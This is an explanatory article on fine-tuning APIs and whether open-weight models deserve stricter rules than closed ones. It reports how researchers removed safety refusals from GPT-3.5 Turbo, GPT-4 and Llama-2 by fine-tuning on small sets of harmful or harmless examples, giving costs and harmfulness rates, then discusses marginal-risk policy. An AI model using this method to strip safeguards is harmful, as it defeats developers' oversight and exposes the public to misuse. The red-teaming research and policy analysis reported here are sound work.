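# Fine-tuning APIs and the distinction between open and closed AI models

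## Why downloadable models are held to be more dangerous

A fine-tuning API is an online service that lets a customer train an AI company's model further without having a copy of it. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and by the end of that year two groups of researchers had used OpenAI's service to remove most of the safety behaviour from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their results bear on a long-running dispute over whether models that anyone can download deserve tighter rules than models that stay on their developer's computers. Much of the case for tighter rules rests on the claim that anyone who downloads a model can train the safeguards out of it. That case needs at least some revision if a paying customer can do the same to a model that nobody can download.

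### Weights, access and safety training

A language model is essentially a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the values that specify how a model transforms an input into an output. Training changes them repeatedly until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design has, for practical purposes, the model. The paper gives the size of the files as usually less than 256 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a portable drive.

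An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models or the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source", which is somewhat loose because most developers don't release the training data or training code. Seger and colleagues also use the term this way, to mean that the weights and the model's design are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers.

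The line between open and closed models is less sharp than those terms imply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are all public. The fourth level, the last before downloadable weights, is fine-tuning through an API, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example. They note that people often count this level as closed.

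Developers have good reasons to publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions benefits to outside researchers, who can check a developer's claims; to organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises; and to speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. The dispute is over the risks that accompany these benefits.

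The safeguards that come with a downloaded model depend on how its developers made it safe. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and after this stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as any other text. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse such requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The learned refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a developer cannot lock them separately. Providers usually add a second layer of protection outside the model, with filters that block some requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, and the power to close a customer's account.

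### What a fine-tuning API does

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model on a machine they choose, while the provider of a closed model runs the fine-tuning for them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes the process for closed models. The customer writes and uploads example conversations, the provider trains its model on them in its own private environment, and the customer receives a new address where their software can send requests to the fine-tuned model. The customer can use it like any other model on the service, but never sees the model's weights, before or after training. In OpenAI's service at the time, the only training setting the customer controlled was the number of passes over the data.

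Each example consists of a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message, and the answer that the customer wants. OpenAI's illustration, preserved in a repost of *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, was an assistant that occasionally misspells words. According to Glamsham's *OpenAI adds fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo*, businesses could give the model a consistent brand voice, and early testers had shortened their prompts by up to 90% by training the instructions into the model. OpenAI is now phasing out the service, and in May 2026 closed it to organisations that had not used it before.

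Qi and colleagues write the objective of the training as follows:

$$
\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)
$$

In words: find the change in the weights that makes the customer's target answers as probable as possible. The symbols are these.

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model before fine-tuning, with its safety training already in them.
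- $\Delta\theta$ is the change to those weights, so $\theta + \Delta\theta$ are the weights of the new model.
- $m$ is the number of examples, and $i$ counts through them.
- $s_i$, $u_i$ and $a_i$ are the system prompt, the user's message and the target answer in example $i$.
- $p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$ is the probability that the new model produces exactly that answer, given that prompt and message.
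- $-\log$ turns a high probability into a small penalty and a low probability into a large one.
- $\operatorname{argmin}$ means "the value of $\Delta\theta$ for which the total penalty is smallest".

Suppose a garden shop wants its assistant to sound like its staff. It uploads fifty customer questions about deliveries and plant care, each with an answer in the shop's chatty style. If the original model gives one of these answers a probability of 0.01, the penalty for that example is the negative natural logarithm of 0.01, or about 4.6. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. (Real answers run to many words and have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Training nudges the weights to reduce the total penalty across all fifty examples, and the assistant starts to sound like the shop's staff.

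Suppose somebody asks the same assistant for help with forging a receipt, which the original model would have refused. None of the fifty examples resembles this request, so the sum is the same whether the new model refuses or helps. The objective has no term for keeping earlier safety behaviour, so a change to the weights that destroys the refusals scores as well as one that preserves them, as long as both get the ferns right. Any safety behaviour that survives does so because training starts from $\theta$ and usually does not move the weights very far from it, but this is not guaranteed. Qi and colleagues point to catastrophic forgetting, the known tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier while learning something new. If a customer's target answers themselves comply with harmful requests, the training directly teaches the model not to refuse.

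Qi and colleagues could run this procedure themselves on Llama-2, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo they could only submit data and examine the results. For the closed model, the formula therefore describes standard practice rather than code they had inspected. A provider can also add its own safeguards around the training. But the formula is the same whether $\theta$ is held on a hobbyist's rented machine or in OpenAI's data centre.

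### The hazard argument

The argument for treating open-weight models as a special hazard runs roughly like this:

1. People can train away the safeguards in an open-weight model.
2. The developer cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, and cannot moderate that use.
3. Nobody can recall the copies once they are out.
4. So the release of weights needs restrictions that access to a closed model does not.

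All three premises appear in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, had asked for views on models with widely available weights. Withers replied in April 2024 that users with access to weights can reverse safety training "at relative ease and low cost", that the provider of a hosted model can filter queries, watch for misuse and revoke access while the publisher of a downloadable one largely cannot, and that release is "effectively irreversible". Even so, Withers called it a potentially attractive strategy for the United States to encourage the spread of models at or slightly above the level of Chinese models and to discourage it for the most advanced ones.

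Seger and colleagues had made the fuller case some months earlier. Unlike the short version, their case applies only to models capable enough for the loss of their safeguards to matter. In 2023 they thought that existing models had arguably not reached that point for the most extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, but that the next generation might. They concluded that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, "at least initially", and that developers should consider alternatives such as staged release or supervised access for researchers.

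The concern has persisted as open-weight models have improved, and some developers who publish weights now share it. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework, published in November 2026, for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights. They state each of the premises and draw a version of the conclusion, that an open-weight developer should set the capability level that triggers extra caution lower than a closed developer would, because it cannot fall back on monitoring or restricted access. DeepSeek adopted a similar policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses downloadable models separately from its hosted services and tests them without the service's safeguards. For models at the global frontier in a risk area, DeepSeek will withhold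 the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

The premise that copies cannot be recalled seems close to undeniable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Websites that host weights can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved. Even weights given to a limited group can leak. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta gave the first LLaMA weights only to approved researchers, and that somebody leaked them within a week.

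The premise about visibility also holds, though visibility is a matter of degree. A provider can log requests, check who its customers are and trace an abusive pattern to an account, but it can do none of this for a model running on a stranger's computer. Tse and colleagues concede that even API providers see little of what their customers eventually do with the answers. Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the owner of a fine-tuning API can also inspect the training data that a customer uploads, which they treated as an advantage of closed models. How much this inspection catches is an empirical question.

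The remaining claim is that people can train the safeguards away, and for open-weight models the evidence is strong. A user who runs the model can leave out any external filter. Removing the refusals takes only a little training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They expect that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can at best make this laborious. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial hardware and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. However, one such actor can share the altered copy with everyone else.

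The conclusion is that open weights need restrictions that closed access does not, but a weakness that both kinds of model share cannot justify treating them differently. Bengio and colleagues carefully write that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models, which leaves open the possibility of removing them from closed ones too. Casper and colleagues go a little further, acknowledging in a footnote that several of the studies they cite for the danger of tampering with open-weight models demonstrated it through fine-tuning APIs.

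*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges that Zhan and colleagues removed RLHF protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but maintains that doing so is "far cheaper" when the weights are public. The reported prices do not clearly support this. Lermen spent up to $200 on an open-weight model, while Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and methods differ, and once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, later users don't have to pay to strip them again. Still, the figures make it hard to conclude that keeping the weights secret had kept the safeguards in place. Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues attack this first premise when it is read as a claim about what sets open-weight models apart.

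## Experiments that removed safety training from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

When OpenAI launched its fine-tuning service, it wrote in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it aimed to preserve the model's safety features during fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning for GPT-4 would follow in the autumn. The two groups that tested whether those features survived published their results in October and November 2023. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments don't show how current products behave, but the later policy argument still relies on them.

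### One test for an open and a closed model

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, fine-tuned two models on the same data and tested both the same way before and after. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closed, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights. Meta had also trained its model to refuse harmful requests, partly with RLHF.

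The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. The researchers took the categories from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, which range from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. They left out a few prohibited uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal advice, because OpenAI's unmodified models already complied with most of those requests. No test instruction appeared in the harmful training data. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so that a change in the score would reflect the fine-tuning and not the prompt.

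GPT-4 scored each answer using the relevant company's usage policy, the instruction and a set of scoring rules. Scores ranged from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does exactly what the user asked, in clear breach of the policy). The main figure is the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that scored 5. This standard is fairly strict, because an answer that contains prohibited material without really doing what the user wanted scores 4 or less.

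In the first experiment the training examples were openly harmful, and both models went through them five times. The harmfulness rates were as follows.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. On Llama, the same ten examples updated the weights only five times. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, and Qi and colleagues took this imbalance as a sign that safety training makes only superficial changes to a model. When they used ten examples with no openly harmful content, the rate of harmful responses still rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

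Llama-2-7b-Chat's lower rate in the table may partly reflect poor answers rather than surviving refusals, because a score of 5 requires a competent answer as well as a willing one, and Llama was a much weaker model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues also tested their 100-example models on a public set of 520 harmful instructions, using a cruder check that only looks for standard refusal phrases. On this test, the share of responses without such a phrase rose more for Llama, from 0% to 95.6%, than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.4% to 85.0%. The experiment covered only one model of each kind, and OpenAI's training settings were mostly hidden, so the results don't establish whether open or closed models are easier to corrupt. They do show that very little training removed most refusals from both models.

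Because a language model may grade another model's answers unreliably, four of the authors scored 400 answers themselves under the same rules. Their agreement with GPT-4 on whether an answer was harmful was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the full five-point scale, it was only 0.54. The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, particularly because they depend on distinguishing a 4 from a 5 and the human graders were not independent of the study. But grading errors could not plausibly explain the rise from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the cruder check, which uses no judge, found an increase of about the same size.

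The researchers also tried mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data, a remedy that the provider of a fine-tuning API could apply to every customer's data. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the original model's rate.

### Loss of safety from harmless data

Customers could also weaken the safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on two widely used public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, going through each collection once. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. (The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt.) Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, and a third collection,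 which combined images with text, raised it from 0% to 18.8%. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations, catastrophic forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Under the second explanation, a model learns to be safe partly by learning when not to help, and training that rewards only helpfulness works against this.

These effects are much smaller and less stable than those of harmful examples. On the public set of 520 instructions, the Llama model that had reached 16.1% in the main test reached only 5.2%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0.8% to 20.2%. Longer training did not steadily raise the rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell back to 23.0% after five passes over the first collection, perhaps because the model had fitted the training data so closely that it answered harmful requests badly too. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently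 among the worst affected of the 11 categories. Qi and colleagues thought this might reflect gaps in the original safety training or the mix of text that the models first learned from.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) later reported the same kind of loss in Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral after training on material as innocuous as school mathematics problems, and treats it as a case of forgetting. The underlying knowledge probably remains, however. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* presents evidence that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to parts of the model with less influence on its answers, without erasing it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which as few as 100 harmless examples can disrupt while the model's general ability declines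 only mildly. A few safety examples can then restore the refusals, which would be hard to explain if the model could no longer recognise harmful requests internally.

A related explanation, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. Models write one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a model that opens with an apology will usually go on to refuse. Teaching the model that opening is therefore an easy way to get refusals in training, but it leaves the rest of the answer largely unchanged. Fine-tuning can then undo the safety training by changing only how answers begin. In support of this explanation, the paper found that safety lasted better when the fine-tuning procedure limited how much those first tokens could change.

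The second explanation, an inherent tension, is more contested. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep as it learns a new task, and support them with numerical experiments. The lead author, Pin-Yu Chen, also co-wrote the 2023 study. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the loss comes from poor training settings. They made unsafe answers less common just by choosing better values for settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). The 2023 results partly support them. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta recommended, it generally lost more of its safety.

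These two positions are compatible, since there may be a limit that no training method can beat while ordinary fine-tuning falls well short of it. It seems fairly clear that the loss of safety from harmless data is common but not inevitable, and that its size depends a good deal on how the training is run. OpenAI ran the training on its own service in 2023, so even a careful customer could not have applied most of the remedies that Kim and colleagues recommend.

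### GPT-4 and retained ability

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, would retain its safety training better. The researchers worked under a red-teaming arrangement with OpenAI, in which outsiders attack a system so that its developer can learn about its weaknesses. OpenAI did not generally offer fine-tuning of GPT-4 at the time, so the experiment shows what invited researchers could do to GPT-4 through the service, not what an ordinary customer could have done. The researchers had no more control over the training itself than other users of the service.

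The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, then tested it on 59 harmful prompts that were not in the training set. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of them (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). The 6.8% figure slightly overstates the original model's failings, because the researchers thought that three of those four prompts, on topics like promoting gambling, did not clearly break OpenAI's rules. When they fine-tuned on random subsets of the data, about 30 examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers close to 100%, although more of those answers came with warnings or discouragement.

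Zhan and colleagues estimate that repeating the whole process would cost under $245, most of it for the labour of preparing the training examples. The fine-tuning itself accounts for about $63. This figure is a guess, because OpenAI had published no price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The researchers assumed it would cost thirty times as much as fine-tuning GPT-3.5, in line with the difference in price for using the two models.

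Zhan and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned GPT-4 on standard benchmarks unrelated to harmful requests, to check whether the training had made it less capable. Freely downloadable models with no safeguards already existed in 2023, so the reason for someone seeking harmful help to corrupt a closed model was its greater capability. If the fine-tuning that removed GPT-4's refusals also reduced it to the level of the downloadable models, a fine-tuning API would give that person nothing new, and keeping the weights private would still protect the most important thing, the model's extra capability.

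| Benchmark | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
| AGIEval (questions from human admission and qualification exams) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reading of ambiguous sentences) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |
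| TruthfulQA (only whether answers are informative) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

The fine-tuned model scored slightly lower on four of the five tests and slightly higher on the fifth, and it stayed well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on nearly all of them. By this measure, removing GPT-4's refusals barely reduced its capabilities.

The evidence from GPT-3.5 Turbo is more mixed. Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of general conversation in which another model scores answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 8.00 and the version trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2's largest chat model. But the version trained on ten examples without openly harmful content fell to 6.62, and one of the versions trained on harmless data fell to 6.68. A person with bad intentions would have lost little by starting from the largest Llama 2 model instead of using either of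 these. Qi and colleagues had expected some decline from the harmless data, because it was of lower quality than the original model's training. On a handful of legal tasks, the version trained on harmful examples did better than the original where the answer was free text and worse where it was a single word or letter.

### Compliance and harm

Both teams measured compliance, meaning whether a model goes along with a request it ought to refuse. In Zhan and colleagues' study, one author generated the answers and another labelled them without knowing which model each came from. They counted an answer as harmful if it gave useful information, even when it also tried to talk the user out of acting on it. This is a looser standard than the other study's, which required a score of 5 from GPT-4, so Zhan and colleagues' 94.9% is not directly comparable with the other study's 88.8%. Zhan and colleagues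 used only 59 prompts, so each one moves their rate by almost two percentage points, but no reasonable relabelling would close the gap of 52 prompts between the original and fine-tuned models.

The 59 prompts also came from the same pool as the training examples, which made the test easy, so Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder prompts on more dangerous subjects. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of them outright. It refused the other six until the researchers added further persuasion in the conversation. The same persuasion did not work on the original model. Fine-tuning therefore weakened GPT-4's refusals well beyond the kind of request in its training examples, but did not remove them completely.

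Neither study was designed to test whether any of these answers would have helped someone do damage. Nobody acted on the answers, and neither team compared them with what a person could find through a web search. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their test looks for inappropriate content and does not assess how realistic, practical or severe the harm is. Their harmfulness rate counts a campaign leaflet and working malware equally. Zhan and colleagues come closest to a comparison when they remark that open-weight models struggled with one of their harder requests, but they do not measure the difference. An experiment on real harm would need people with and without the fine-tuned model to attempt the same task, and experts to judge how far each group got.

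The models' compliance is enough to test the narrower claim that private weights keep safety training in place, regardless of how useful the answers were to a criminal. In February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) also found the same weakness in the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, in *Illusory Safety*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI.

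## What the experiments imply for policy on open-weight models

In January 2024, policymakers were considering export controls and other limits on the release of model weights, partly for safety reasons. That month, the researchers who had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 published a policy brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuning APIs have removed much of the difference between open and closed models that such limits assume. It advises policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risk, more than on whether a model is open or closed.

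They also considered closed developers' arguments. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3.5 and similar models were not high-risk as long as the provider excluded high-risk uses in its guidelines, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions. But by then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon had all launched or announced ways for customers to fine-tune models. Guardrails are a weaker reason to trust a company's model if the company also sells a service that lets customers remove them.

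### "Closer" risks and "the same risks"

The brief objects that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk profile of closed models "closer to that of open models". It also makes a stronger version of this objection, that customers can customize most closed models just like open ones, "resulting in the same risks".

The weaker claim follows almost directly from the experiments. Before the fine-tuning API existed, a user who wanted GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave had to trick it with prompts. Afterwards, the user could remove most of its refusals by fine-tuning it for a few cents.

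Henderson and colleagues say that getting around the guardrails is "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones, which is a fair summary of what they found for the two models they tested. The stronger claim, that closed and open models are equally risky, also assumes that what happens after the guardrails are removed is the same for both. The experiments didn't test that assumption, since they didn't measure how long a corrupted model would last on OpenAI's servers if a criminal used it heavily, or whether anyone at OpenAI would notice.

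Henderson and colleagues make a weaker claim elsewhere, where they call the two risk profiles "similar" and concede that closed models may prove easier to protect. They add that this protection could reduce customers' privacy somewhat, for example if companies automatically inspected all customer data.

Only some of the possible defences they list can be imposed on users who run an open model themselves. Before releasing either kind of model, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the original training data or try to build a model that resists harmful fine-tuning. The other defences are screening the customer's training data, filtering the model's answers and repeating the safety training after the customer's fine-tuning. The provider of a closed model can impose these on an unwilling user because it controls access to the model, but nobody can do so when the model runs on the user's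 own machine.

In early 2024 this advantage was mostly potential. Henderson and colleagues considered none of the defences foolproof, and they had already got past one, content moderation tools, using small training sets without openly harmful content. Their description of open and closed models as being on "a relatively even playing field" was therefore a reasonable judgement of how well the defences worked at the time, but it was less accurate about which defences each kind of developer could ever use.

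Most of their practical recommendations hold even if the stronger claim is wrong. They wanted providers to warn customers that fine-tuning may undo a model's guardrails, since a company could fine-tune a safe model for a school app and unknowingly make it unsafe. They wanted governments to encourage developers to share their safety tools, so that customers could repair the damage from fine-tuning. They also wanted governments to protect researchers who test models responsibly from legal liability. These recommendations make sense for both open and closed models.

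### Marginal risk

The objection has force because of a principle that many people on both sides of the dispute accept, which is that a special rule for open-weight models should answer to a risk that open weights add. The name for this is marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the added risk of releasing AI openly, compared with the risks from existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. As a subtraction:

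$$
\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{baseline}}
$$

Here $R_{\text{open}}$ is the harm to expect if a developer publishes a model's weights, and $R_{\text{baseline}}$ is the harm to expect if it doesn't, given everything else that people can already use. Nobody can reliably estimate either term, but invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to 10 units of harm, and that offering it only through a tightly controlled chat service would lead to 2. The marginal risk of publication is then 8. In the weaker version of the objection, the developer adds a fine-tuning API and the expected harm from the closed version rises to 7. The marginal risk falls to 3, which weakens the case for a special rule. In the stronger version, the closed figure rises to 10, so the marginal risk is zero and a rule that applies only to open weights has no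 extra harm to prevent.

Throughout this example, the harm from the open model stays at 10. The marginal risk falls only because the closed alternative has become more dangerous, so the fall is hardly a reason to worry less about either model. The objection also depends on what closed providers choose to sell. If the developer withdraws the fine-tuning API, the marginal risk goes back up to 8 without any change to the open model.

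Assessing marginal risk separately for each release can also miss cumulative risk. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that many small increments can add up to a substantial increase. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than what already exists, each one passes the test and becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues share this concern and suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

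The idea entered the policy debate largely through Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises an earlier brief in which Bommasani and others ask policymakers to judge open models against closed models or older technology. They also recommend looking for "choke points" downstream of the model where intervention might work better. A social media platform, for instance, can remove fake sexual images regardless of which model made them.

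Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea into a six-step assessment. An analyst should:

1. specify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. give evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how hard the addition would be to defend against;
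6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

They also applied the method to two threats. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Closed providers can enforce guardrails on their image generators, but users of open ones can easily get around them, and non-experts can produce such images with a model that someone has fine-tuned on one person's face. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because monitoring a closed model might not help much when a defender looking for a flaw to fix can send the same request as an attacker.

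The judgement on software flaws is from February 2024, and models have since become far better at hacking. But the contrast between the two cases still matters, because a provider's control over a closed model reduces harm only when the provider can recognise misuse, which is much easier for some kinds of misuse than for others.

### What a fine-tuning API shares with open weights

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. The stronger version of the objection would be right only if a fine-tuning API gave its users all five, or at least all those that affect risk.

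| Property of open-weight models | Does a fine-tuning API give users the same? |
|---|---|
| Broader access: almost anyone can get the weights, and limits on who may use them are hard to enforce | Partly. Many people can sign up, but the provider can turn customers away. |
| Greater customizability: users can change the model by any method they like | Largely. Customers can fine-tune on their own examples, but only by the provider's method. |
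| Local use: users can run the model on their own hardware without sharing data | No. Training data and requests go to the provider. |
| No way to rescind access: existing copies stay in use | No. The provider can delete the fine-tuned model or close the account. |
| No way to monitor or moderate use: the developer does not see requests by default | No. The provider can inspect training data, requests and answers. |

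The API therefore gives customers much of one property, customizability, and fairly little of the other four. But Kapoor and colleagues describe fine-tuning through closed providers as more restrictive and more costly than fine-tuning open models, and users who have the weights can also compress a model, remove parts of it or study its internal workings. Ordinary fine-tuning was still enough to remove refusals, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closed models that allow fine-tuning have similar problems.

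The comparison between open and closed models is least clear for broader access. Using a fine-tuning API takes only an account and a small data file, so a person with little money or expertise may well find it easier to remove the safeguards from a closed model than from one of the largest open-weight models. But this difference lasts only until someone more capable shares an open model with its safeguards already removed.

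Rescinding access also has limits. A provider can stop further use by closing an account, but it can't take back answers the customer has already received. Closing the account afterwards does nothing if all the damage comes from a single answer, but it could matter a great deal if a criminal needs the model's help for weeks, as in a long campaign of fraud or hacking.

These differences seem enough to refute the claim that the risks are the same. The experiments concern how easily users can remove safeguards, which falls under customizability. The other properties determine who can use the corrupted model, for how long, and whether anyone can find out. Henderson himself co-wrote the paper with the five properties, published a month after the HAI brief, so it is perhaps best to read "the same risks" as a loose statement of the weaker claim.

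### The US government's answer

The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had asked for views on open weights, published its report in July 2024. In the *Background* chapter, the agency cites Zhan and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4 and acknowledges that users can get around some safeguards in closed models by fine-tuning them through APIs. But it maintains that there are "significantly fewer model-based safeguards for open weight models overall".

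NTIA gives no measurement to support this comparison, and its wording is slightly unclear. If "model-based safeguards" means the refusals that developers train into the weights, the experiments count against the comparison, because the open and the closed model both lost most of their refusals. The comparison is much more convincing if it includes the filters, monitoring and account controls around a closed model. NTIA covers these separately, when it says that developers who publish weights give up the ability to control or see what users do.

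NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, an approach with broad support in the public comments, including those from Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater with public weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. A danger that arises equally from open and closed models therefore does not count. NTIA explained that this would avoid restrictions on open models that are "unduly stricter" than those on systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Henderson and colleagues make essentially the same point.

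NTIA also saw that people could abuse this reasoning. It warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that governments should manage the risks of both, though perhaps by different means. This seems right, because marginal risk can show that a rule is unfairly selective without showing that the conduct it would forbid is safe. If a closed model's safeguards fail, the sensible response is to fix or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

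NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them, at least for the models of the time, mainly because the evidence was limited. It called on the government to collect evidence, maintain indicators of specific risks, set thresholds for them, and keep open the option of restricting access to weights if the evidence later justified it. According to the report, quantifying marginal risks would be extremely difficult even for someone who could predict perfectly how models would perform.

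NTIA itself pointed out that, under this approach, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after the dangerous models were out. Its partial remedy was to watch the leading closed models, since open ones tend to catch up within months or years. In 2024, most commenters who estimated the delay put it between six and eighteen months. By July 2026 it seems to have been at the short end of that range, at least for hacking ability. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this area. That leaves a government little time to notice a danger in a closed model, agree on a rule and put it into force before an open model catches up.

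### Rules that depend on public weights

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest current example of a law that distinguishes models by openness. As Kapoor and colleagues note, it exempts open models from some of its obligations. Offering fine-tuning does not qualify a closed model for this exemption, however much customers can change the model. That is defensible if the exemption rewards the benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders examine a model, because a fine-tuning API mostly doesn't provide them. It would be harder to defend if the exemption rests on a judgement that open models are less dangerous.

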